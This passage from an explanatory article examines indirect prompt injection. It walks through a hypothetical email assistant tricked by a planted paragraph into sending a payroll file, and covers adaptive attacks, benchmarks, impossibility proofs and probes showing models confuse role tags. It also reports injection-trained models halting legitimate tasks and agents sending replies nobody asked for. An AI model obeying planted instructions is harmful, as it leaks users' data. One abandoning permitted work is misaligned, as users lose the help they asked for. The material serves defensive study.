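# Indirect prompt injection: can training the model fix it, or must the system around the model change?

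## What indirect prompt injection is, and the two views of its cause

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The attacker puts instructions in something the software will later read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the software follows them as though its own user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account. The instructions may be invisible to a person looking at the same page. *How Microsoft Defends Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the examples of white text on a white background and non-printing characters, and adds that an ordinary text file works just as well. Microsoft says the technique is one of the most common in the AI vulnerability reports it receives.

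An attack can do more harm when the software can do more. A chatbot under such an attack might give a misleading answer, whereas an agent, which acts on the user's behalf, might send a file or move money. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes prompt injection as older than agents but far more dangerous with them because they can take such actions.

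People who work on indirect prompt injection disagree about its cause. Some think it comes from a flaw in what the model has learned, and that better training can fix it. Others blame the design of any system that passes strangers' text to a model that can take actions. Which view is right affects how much a company should let an assistant do with an inbox.

### How an agent reads and acts

A language model is a program that reads a sequence of text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The sequence it reads, called its context window, contains the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents, one after another. Special markers called role tags label each stretch of the sequence as coming from the system (the developer), the user, the model itself or a tool. The tags also rank these sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt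 Injection as Role Confusion* that system prompts outrank user messages, and tool outputs "should inform but not command". Developers train models to respect this ranking, called an instruction hierarchy. Their goal is instruction-data separation, the ability to use a passage as information without carrying out commands in it.

A model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as one to open a certain file. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result, the tool output, to the context window. The model then reads the longer sequence and chooses again. A model in such a loop is an agent, and the software around it is the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the company's model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to assemble the whole context afresh each time. The model sees only what the harness gives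 it, and nothing it writes has any effect until the harness acts on it. (The Frontier Model Forum uses "harness" more narrowly and treats guardrails and tools as separate layers. For the dispute about injection the wide sense is more useful, since all of these sit outside the model.)

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the context at step *t* of the loop as

H_t = (s, t_u, a_1…a_(t−1), o_1…o_(t−1))

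where *s* is the system prompt, *t_u* the user's task, the *a*'s are the model's earlier actions and the *o*'s are the tool outputs that came back. Only the *o*'s come from outside. An injection swaps one of them for a contaminated version. Since each context contains all the earlier outputs, the attacker's text then stays in the model's input for the rest of the run, unless the harness takes it out.

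### An email assistant that forwards a file

Suppose an office manager, Dana, asks an assistant to summarise today's email. The assistant has tools for reading mail, opening files and sending mail. The fourth of the six messages comes from a stranger and looks like a supplier's enquiry, but one paragraph contains a request to send the firm's payroll file to an outside address.

| Model call | What the context window holds | What the model produces |
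|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's rules, descriptions of the three tools, Dana's request | A call to the mail reader |
| 2 | All of that, plus the first call and the six messages, tagged as tool output | A call to open the payroll file |
| 3 | All of that, plus the contents of the payroll file | A call to send the file to the stranger's address |
| 4 | All of that, plus a notice that the message has gone | A summary of the day's email |

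The fourth output contains no tool call, so the loop ends. Dana gets a perfectly good summary and may notice nothing.

At the second call, the model should have continued with the summary and perhaps mentioned that a stranger was asking for the payroll file. It could still have stopped at the third call, when the file was in the context window but had not yet left the firm. By the fourth call, it could only have admitted what it had done.

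The harness could also have stopped the attack, and at an earlier point than the model. Before the first call, it could have withheld the file and sending tools, since a summary needs neither. Before the second, it could have held back mail from unknown senders or run a detector over it. Before executing the third call's output, it could have checked the recipient against a list of approved addresses or asked Dana to confirm. The Frontier Model Forum suggests much the same limits for an email agent, but concedes that they make the agent less useful. Dana may want mail from strangers summarised, and people who see a confirmation box often enough start to approve it without reading.

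Microsoft divides such measures into probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The model's good judgement at the second call is a probabilistic defence. The list of approved addresses is deterministic, because ordinary code enforces it whatever the email contains. The detector is harder to place because it sits outside the agent's model but is usually a trained classifier, which can make mistakes.

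The example is also easier than many real cases because Dana asked for something definite. Had she told the assistant to go through her mail and deal with whatever came up, she would have wanted it to carry out some of the requests in those messages. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user requests by how much they leave open. Some specify the action and all its details; some name the action but leave details to the content, as when a user asks the agent to pay a bill; and some let the content determine the action itself. Attacks succeeded much more often against the last kind. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise advises users against very broad instructions. Whether a sentence in an email counts as an instruction therefore depends partly on what the user has delegated, which neither a model nor a harness can determine from the email alone.

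### Where the names come from

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and foresaw cases like Dana's. They listed among the likely targets personal assistants that can read email, reach personal data and send messages. They also tried the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the page open in the browser, and found that text invisible to the user could steer the model. They noted that people had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model.

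The broader term, "prompt injection", is a few months older. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, followed an instruction inside the passage instead. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases (Willison 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*).

Microsoft abbreviates indirect prompt injection as XPIA, which it expands in more than one way. *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (Microsoft, 2025) uses "cross-domain prompt injection". Nakibly (2025), also writing for Microsoft, uses "cross-prompt injection attack" and pairs it with UPIA, for user prompt injection attack. Microsoft (2026) also uses the "cross-prompt" form. The acronym also appears in accounts of real incidents, such as *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of a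 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Why refusing is not enough

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something its developer trained it not to do. Under Willison's definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text. The two categories overlap in some cases. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a source of higher rank, such as the system prompt.

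A model can respond well to a jailbreak by refusing. Dana's request, though, is harmless, and the hostile paragraph arrives among messages that the assistant has to read to do its job. As He and colleagues point out, an agent that halts prevents the theft but also fails the user. If Dana's assistant gave up whenever it met a suspicious message, anyone who knew her address could stop it from working. The researchers warn that if the training signal is one score for the whole run, the model can learn to abandon the task whenever outside data looks odd.

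### Measuring attacks and defences

Evaluating a defence therefore requires at least two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent follows the injected instructions. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the defence in place, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack.

Neither number is very informative unless we know whether it is a rate per attempt or per scenario. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker with a hundred tries gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rate per attempt and a rate per scenario with many attempts can therefore seem to contradict each other even when they describe the same agent.

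It also matters whether the attacker adjusts the attack to the defence. A static attack is written in advance and not adjusted. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, and He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker knows what protections are in place and designs around them, for example by wording a message to get past the detector that Dana's firm uses. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries something, watches the result and revises, for example by sending forty versions of a message and waiting for a payroll file to turn up. Ma and colleagues argue that a defence can do well on static attacks merely by reacting to superficial features of their stock wording.

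Many of the published figures rest on a single benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces with inboxes, calendars, bank accounts and so on, which the agent can read and change through tools. Each workplace has a list of user tasks (summarise these appointments, pay this bill) and a list of injection tasks (send money to this account). The security cases are all the possible pairs of a user task and an injection task from the same workplace. *SecOPD* (2026) reports the counts for a later version, 1.2.1.

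| Workplace | User tasks, 2024 | Injection tasks, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All the growth is in the Workspace suite, which has gone from 38% to 59% of the cases. Suites differ greatly in how easy they are to attack (in 2024, attacks on GPT-4o in the Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time), so an average over all cases can change between versions even if the agent stays the same.

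The attacker's text sits where a stranger's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Code then inspects the workplace to see whether the message went out or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. Their standard attack addresses the model and the user by name and tells the agent that it must do another task before the original one. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the attack's success against GPT-4o.

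A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can mean that the agent resisted the injection, or that it tried to obey but failed to complete the attacker's task. In 2024 the more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones could not finish that task. To check whether an agent can do the injection tasks at all, the benchmark can give it each one as an ordinary request from the user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this as a baseline for what is achievable. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack to exclude runs with harmful side effects, while He and colleagues ask only whether the user's task succeeded. Dana's run, which produced a good summary but let a file be stolen, counts as a success only under the second definition.

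Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, because they thought a fixed set was unsatisfactory. According to Ma and colleagues, most evaluations of defences have still used the fixed, hand-written attacks.

### The training view and the harness view

On the training view, Dana's agent failed at the second model call. The email carried a tag marking it as tool output, but the model gave the tag too little weight. The model learned this behavior, so training can reduce it. The weak form of the view is only that training lowers the risk. The strong form is that training can remove the risk, or lower it enough that the agent needs no other protection.

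The harness view attributes indirect prompt injection to the decision to give untrusted text to a model that can also open the payroll file and send mail. The weak form of this view is that limiting what the model may read and do will help. The strong form is that only these limits will help, because no amount of training will reliably stop the model from mistaking text it reads for instructions.

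The weak forms of the two views are compatible, and most developers seem to act on both. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and lists that training alongside monitoring, sandboxing and requests for confirmation. People seem to express the strong training view more often as a hope about the next model than as a position they defend in print. Recent results solidly support the weak training view. Models trained by He and colleagues had attack success rates of 0% to 10% on AgentDojo under iterative-adaptive attack, with little loss of utility. That is a real reduction, but a 10% success rate is still too high to trust a model with sensitive data such as payroll files.

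The strong harness view has open advocates. An article from the publisher O'Reilly says that prompt injection "isn't a bug a future model will lack" and calls it a structural property of language models. Other well-known warnings claim less, and are compatible with the view that training will eventually solve the problem. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted to having no reliable fix. Willison (2025) quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier's statement that no agentic AI system was secure against such attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a similar warning from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation. Microsoft's position is more practical than either strong view. Microsoft calls the risk inherent in current models, but still tries to prevent and detect injections, and designs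 its products so that those that get through do no harm.

The harness can't stop every attack on the content of an answer, so much still depends on the model. Suppose the stranger's email had asked the assistant to leave the fifth message out of the summary. That attack needs no file and no outgoing mail, so limits on tools and recipients would not prevent it. Debenedetti and colleagues raise a similar case, in which a hotel listing tells the agent to recommend that hotel, and concede that even fairly elaborate isolation would miss it.

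In practice, the two views disagree about whether a well-trained model may hold the file tool and the sending tool in the same run in which it reads strangers' mail. Supporters of the strong training view would allow this once attacks succeed rarely enough for what is at stake, while supporters of the strong harness view would forbid it however well the model scores. Anthropic advises developers to keep asking what a harness can stop doing as models improve, but still recommends user confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Code that compensates for a model's clumsiness becomes unnecessary once the clumsiness is gone, but a check on outgoing mail becomes unnecessary only if the strong training view is right.

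The two views also lead to different predictions. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist an injection. It might register that the text came from a tool, and so ignore any commands in it, however they are worded. Or it might recognise a familiar kind of attack, which would not help against an unfamiliar one. If the training view is right, training should produce the first kind of resistance. That resistance should carry over to attacks unlike those in training and hold up when the attacker adapts, and measurements inside the model should show that it depends on the tags. If the harness view is right, trained models should do well on static attacks but fail against attackers who adapt or keep trying, while a limit in code should block the same action whichever model is used.

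A third possibility is to change the network itself. In his first post on prompt injection, Willison wished for a model with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader replied that one version of GPT-3 already had them and still followed commands in the data, so separating the inputs in the interface was evidently not enough. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the architecture of the time. A different architecture would keep each token's source attached to it throughout the computation. If this works, the network should separate instructions from data better than an ordinary one with the same training, including on attacks that were not in the training data. The harness view would then apply to today's models but not to language models in general.

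## The argument that a single stream of text cannot hold a security boundary

The strong harness view rests mainly on an argument about how language models take in text. It goes roughly like this:

1. The developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent reads all reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. The model picks out what to follow in that sequence by a statistical judgement that it learned in training.
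3. A learned judgement gives no guarantee on inputs that an adversary has chosen.
4. An agent has to read strangers' text to be useful.
5. So some injections will succeed.

In Dana's case, a role tag marks the stranger's email as tool output, but nothing forces the model to act on the tag. The stranger can word the email in any way, and Dana can't do her job without reading mail from strangers. The first four statements are close to true, and most of the difficulty is in what "some" means in the fifth.

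### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection, from which prompt injection takes its name, is a good way to see what a language model lacks. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose Dana's firm has a web page where staff type a supplier's name and get back an email address. A careless programmer builds the command by pasting the typed name into a template:

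`SELECT email FROM suppliers WHERE name = '[typed text]'`

The database receives a single string and works out from the quotation marks where the name begins and ends. Someone who types a quotation mark can therefore end the name early, and the database will treat the rest of the typed text as part of the command. That person might get every address in the table. The standard repair is a parameterised query:

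`SELECT email FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The program sends this line to the database, which determines the command from it. The program sends the typed text separately, and that text can only fill the place of the question mark. If someone types a command there, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name and finds none.

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection without anyone having to recognise the attack. That is why Willison rejects the common argument that no security fix is perfect, so a defence against prompt injection is good enough if it works 99% of the time. He says parameterised queries do protect completely, and that a programmer who forgets to use one can correct the mistake and be fully protected again.

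The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In the post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns that security staff who know SQL injection will expect an equivalent fix. A language model only predicts the next token, and has no stage at which it determines the command before it processes the data. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or they can mark passages as data, but David C describes these methods as adding a distinction to a technology that has none built in.

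It's true that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, but it may still learn one. It has no built-in distinction between French and English either, and it rarely mixes them up (although few people are trying to make it do so). The databases in the example also have an easier job than Dana's assistant. A database only has to compare the typed name with other names, whereas the assistant has to understand the email to summarise it. Even if every token were perfectly labelled, the email would still have to influence what the assistant writes.

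### The confused deputy

David C suggests that designers think of the model as a confused deputy instead, a computer security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The stranger can't open the payroll file but gets it by asking Dana's assistant, which can open it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do.

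The post recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The idea came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while Dana's assistant reads a stranger's email, it could do only what that stranger is allowed to do. David C says that if the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong tool.

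### How far its supporters take the argument

Willison has made versions of this argument since the early days of prompt injection. One of the first posts in Willison's series *Prompt injection* is titled "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI". In *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, Willison (2023) doubted that many proposed solutions would work.

Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan put the case more strongly in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. They call the problem unsolvable and say that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. Later in the essay they are much less sure. They write that scientists don't know how much of the problem is inherent and how much comes from deficient training, and that they themselves don't know whether a model could be immune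 if commands and untrusted text reach it through the same channel. These later statements are easier to defend, and they leave the strong training view open.

OpenAI also accepts much of the argument. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compares prompt injection with scams and concludes that it is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, may meet hostile text in any email, shared document or web page, and OpenAI says that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees challenging. OpenAI's own automated attacker planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. But the post also announces a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, and predicts that such work will keep reducing the risk.

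### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several groups have tried to formalize arguments like this. Their theorems rule out different things, and it isn't obvious which ones apply to an agent like Dana's.

The earliest concerns prompts in general. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

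P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Training can make α, the weight of the bad source, very small. But a prompt changes the weights, because text typical of the bad source makes the model more likely to continue as that source would. Suppose each sentence of a hostile prompt raises the log-odds of the bad source by β on average. The attacker then needs about ln(1/α)/β sentences to make the two sources equally likely. If α is one in a million and β is 1, that is about 14 sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller would add only about seven more.

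Wolf and colleagues used this method to build prompts that worked on real models from the LLaMA family. The result assumes that the bad behaviour comes from a distinct source in the mixture, one that each further sentence can keep favouring, and it isn't clear that an agent forwarding a payroll file fits that description. The mathematics also doesn't account for a model that has learned to treat tool output differently from a user's message. The main theorem shows that a successful prompt exists and how its length grows, but not what share of real attacks would succeed.

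Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) address injection directly in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They assume that trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal processing, that no unforgeable label separates them there, and that the same network decides which tools to call. Many current agents meet these assumptions, at least when no outside check stands between the model and its tools.

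Their security property requires the model to make the same decisions, with the same probabilities, about any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing. A request for the payroll file should get the same treatment in plain English as in base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the network can guarantee this. Part of their proof concerns the lowest possible error in guessing whether an internal representation came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, that error is

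P_e = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when the two kinds of representation never overlap and 0 when they are indistinguishable. Any overlap means some error. The other main step is that a request can take endlessly many forms, and training can cover only a finite number of them.

These steps are sound, but they are compatible with very rare failures. If TV is 0.9998, the best guess is wrong once in 10,000 times. As with every learned skill, training covers only finitely many cases, so we have no proof that the model will handle a new wording correctly. The last lines of the proof seem to treat this lack of proof as proof that the model will fail, which doesn't follow.

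The property is also an odd measure of resistance to injection. An agent that forwarded the payroll file to any stranger who asked, in any wording, would satisfy it, while an agent whose chance of forwarding the file varied between one in a billion and two in a billion would violate it. In a small test by Pant and colleagues, two models refused all five attacks, although the length and wording of their answers changed. The researchers acknowledge that they rule out only guaranteed, perfect prevention. They also exempt systems in which something outside the network, such as the list of approved addresses at Dana's firm, authorises tool calls.

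*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. It proves that no such wrapper can have all three of these properties: it is continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and it makes every prompt safe. On a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged changes nothing until the edge of the safe region. If it is also continuous, it can't change the prompt at the edge either, and that prompt isn't strictly safe.

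Real text doesn't vary continuously, and the version of the theorem for finite sets of prompts is much less worrying. It only requires a fully effective wrapper to sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. Any filter that deletes an injection does this, since Dana's mail without the hostile paragraph is the same as mail that never contained it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, output filters and human review from their result, which also doesn't apply to a model with no unsafe prompts.

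Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. An attacker can hide an instruction inside a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve it, but the filter can't distinguish the puzzle from an innocent prompt. This result relies on cryptographic assumptions and on a specially constructed model, whose behaviour the researchers admit may be contrived. They argue that filters can't replace good judgement inside the model, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix injection with a lightweight detector. Their position is close to that of people who support training as the fix.

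A limit on actions is different because it doesn't have to interpret the prompt. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) makes the difference precise. If a model can produce any finite string, a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every output, whether the policy forbids it. No such algorithm exists for a policy such as "never write a program that will do harm when someone runs it". But a monitor that sees every action and can stop it in time can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly. So the harness can enforce a ban on mail to unapproved addresses without error, even though no general method exists for judging whether a message is harmless.

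Amer and colleagues limit what they claim about injection. One of their proofs involves a reader that exactly executes any program encoded in a message, with unlimited time and memory, and they say that reading documents doesn't by itself make an agent such a reader. Real outputs also have a maximum length, so a perfect guard exists in principle, even if nobody can find it. They also prove that the theorem sets no minimum for average error, but add that a low average isn't very reassuring when an adversary chooses the cases.

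None of these five results gives a minimum attack success rate for a real agent.

### From no guarantee to some successes

"Some injections will succeed" could describe one email in ten or one in ten million, and the difference matters a great deal. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success and attempts were independent, an agent could face 10,000 of them with about a 1% chance that any would succeed. The first four premises don't rule out a model that good. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this calculation understates the risk, and the fifth statement is probably true given enough effort against enough agents.

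People also read instructions and data through one channel. A clerk reads a note from the boss and a letter from a con artist with the same eyes, and firms still let clerks handle money. Schneier and Raghavan's essay begins with a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. Workers almost never comply, because they know who is asking and what is normal, and can stop to ask a manager. But the essay also describes a man who phoned restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees.

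So a single channel needn't make judgement useless, and firms don't rely on judgement alone. Many require a second signature on a large payment. But models may be more exposed than clerks, because an attacker may be able to rehearse thousands of times against the same model that Dana's firm uses, which is hard to do with a particular clerk. A wording that works on that model may also work on many other firms' agents.

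The first premise also depends on a design decision that developers could change. David C defines prompt injection as what happens when developers join their instructions to untrusted content in one prompt. The harness does this joining, and it could do less of it. For example, it could give Dana's mail to a second model with no tools and show her the summary. CaMeL, which a later section covers, keeps strangers' text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

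Some systems of this kind can still offer guarantees. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. Suppose that as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the harness permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that injections can then leak only what the plan could have leaked anyway. Withdrawing the tools later leaves a gap in which an attack can succeed.

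The proof covers a wide range of model behaviour, but assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys it. It doesn't cover agents in which the model chooses every call, as Dana's assistant does. The guarantee also limits what an agent can do, since one that loses its mail tool when it reads a message can't answer that message. The fourth premise is therefore true but incomplete, because although useful agents must read strangers' text, only some tasks require them to keep powerful tools afterwards.

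### When the content is supposed to give instructions

Those tasks raise a problem that the architectural argument leaves out. A checklist in a file is an instruction if Dana says "do what the checklist in this file says", but it is data if she says "summarise this file". A label that marks the file as tool output is correct in both cases, but it doesn't determine whether the model should follow the checklist.

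Training a model to resist injection can also make it fail to follow legitimate instructions from tools. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool output that tells the agent to confirm a request with a code from the user's inbox. They found that models trained to resist injection would carry out a task up to such a step and then stop. In one case the model asked the user for a code it could have looked up, although the user had told it to finish the job alone. Dhouib and colleagues reduced the problem by training on tasks that require the model to follow legitimate guidance from tools. On AgentDojo, their version of Gemma lost one percentage point of utility, compared with seven for an earlier method that resisted static attacks equally well.

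*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tests whether models notice what the user has delegated. It uses 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In each pair, one email claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, and the other says something neutral, such as that an automatic reply would be fine. In half the tests the user wants replies sent, and in the other half the user wants only a task such as a summary.

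| Model | Replies sent when the user wanted them | Replies sent when the user did not: neutral email | Replies sent when the user did not: email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 97–98% | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign-70B, the same model trained to resist injection | Over 99% | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The false claim of authority made only a small difference. Both models often replied just because an email invited a reply, and the model with the extra training did so more often. An unwanted acknowledgement is a fairly mild failure, and the developer's rules in the test allowed replies when appropriate, which may have affected the results. Still, SecAlign's training hadn't taught the model to check what the user had asked for.

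Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then give an informal impossibility argument. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act only if the claim is true, but the email reads the same either way. Ignoring all such claims would block honest requests, while accepting them all would let fraudulent ones through. The argument seems right as long as the agent has only the email to go on. But if the firm keeps a record of approvals that the sender can't alter, a harness could check the claim there.

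But the harness can't avoid the problem in general. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free. A strict rule that nothing a stranger receives may depend on the user's private data would stop the assistant from doing its job. Detectors have similar trouble. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, separates instructions that change the subject from those that stay on it, such as by altering an amount or a recipient in the user's task. A filter has to distinguish the on-topic kind from legitimate content. The rules of *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for injections, exempt instructions that the task requires and anything from a source the user has named. If the user asks for Alice's email to be read, instructions in that email don't count as an attack. This is reasonable if Alice is honest, but it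 also exempts instructions from someone who has broken into her account.

The architectural argument shows that nobody can certify, from training alone, that an agent of the usual design will resist every injected instruction. If a single leak of the payroll file would be intolerable, that is reason enough to remove the file tool while the assistant reads strangers' mail, however well the model scores on injection tests. For mistakes that a firm could tolerate, the decision depends on measuring how often attacks succeed, how quickly that rate rises with the attacker's effort, and whether a trained model uses the role tags or has just learned what familiar attacks look like.

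## What measurements inside models show about the boundary

One way to test whether a model separates instructions from data is to put the same sentence among its instructions and inside a document. If the model responds to the sentence the same way in both places, it isn't separating the two. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*

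### The separation score

They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let *s* be a task, *d* some data, and *x* an extra sentence that reads like a task of its own. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

The first term inside *D* is the model's range of likely outputs when *x* is in the data, and the second is the range when *x* is in the instructions. *D* measures the difference between the two, and *E* averages it over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs without marking the boundary would receive the same string both times and score zero.

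Nobody can compare all the outputs a model might produce, so the practical version of the score checks whether a particular word appears in the output. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the extra sentence asks what a group of crows is called. If the model answers the question, its output will contain the word "murder", and otherwise it almost certainly won't. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 such questions when they are in its instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is the share of the 80 that it doesn't answer when they are in the data, which is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility score is the share of all 100 that it answers when they are in its instructions, which is 80%.

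Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, all now old, on 9,160 cases. Separation scores ranged from 13% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to 73% for Google's Gemma-2B, with GPT-4 at 21%. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers suspected that small models struggled to do two tasks at once, which may have made them seem better at separation than they were.

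The researchers' attempts to raise the scores are more interesting today than the scores themselves. Fine-tuning raised the average for seven open models from 38% to 96%, but utility fell from 68% to 50%, and Llama-2's fell from 83% to 17%. The researchers concluded that a real solution would probably need something new, perhaps in the architecture. Without any fine-tuning, a prompt that marked the task and the data, and told the model to follow only the task, raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95% and also raised its utility. GPT-4 had helped to write the test cases, which may have inflated its score, and it still answered hundreds of questions that it should have ignored. But the increase suggests that GPT-4 could usually tell the task from the data when prompted to. In the first version of the test, the data had arrived as a user message, and chat models are supposed to answer users' questions.

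The score depends only on outputs, so it can't show why a model answers the crow question. The model may have lost track of where the question came from, or it may have kept track and answered anyway. In the second case, training can build on information the model already has, and the model only has to learn to act on it. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the network's internal state.

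### Role probes

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the token from a weighted sum of those numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that would predict which role a model assigns to a piece of text.

Ordinary conversations are bad training material for such a probe because text in user tags also sounds like a user, so the probe could learn to detect the style instead of the tags. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one, unchanged, in five different sets of tags, for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and a tool. They also padded the sequences so that position wouldn't give the role away, and left out the hidden states of the tags themselves. The probe could then learn only from the tags'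 effect on the hidden states of the words inside them.

For each token the probe gives a probability for each role. The probability that a token with hidden state *h* belongs to the model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is its "CoTness":

CoTness = P(CoT | h)

Userness, Toolness and Systemness work the same way.

The first test used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and a short conversation about growing tomatoes. The conversation contained the user's questions, the model's reasoning and its answers. The researchers ran it through the model with the correct tags, then with no tags, and then with everything inside user tags.

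| Tags around the conversation | Average CoTness of the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

The reasoning text had a Userness of only 2% even inside user tags. So a probe that had learned only the effect of tags responded almost entirely to writing style. The network seems to represent text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way.

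In a second test, which is closer to injection, Ye and colleagues put real users' messages from 200 conversations inside tool tags. If the tags alone determined the scores, Userness would fall to about zero and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
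| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

To any of these models, a request in a stranger's email probably looks a lot like a request from Dana.

Position can also mislead a model. In gpt-oss-20b, a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation had a Systemness of about 5%, while untagged text at the very beginning came close to 100%. This may help explain why models sometimes let a user override the developer's rules. In 160 prompts where the user's and developer's instructions conflicted, the ratio of Systemness to Userness was a better predictor than prompt length of which one a model followed, although far from a perfect one.

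### From confused roles to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues call this effect role confusion. Text that imitates a role gets that role's authority. They tested the idea with two attacks.

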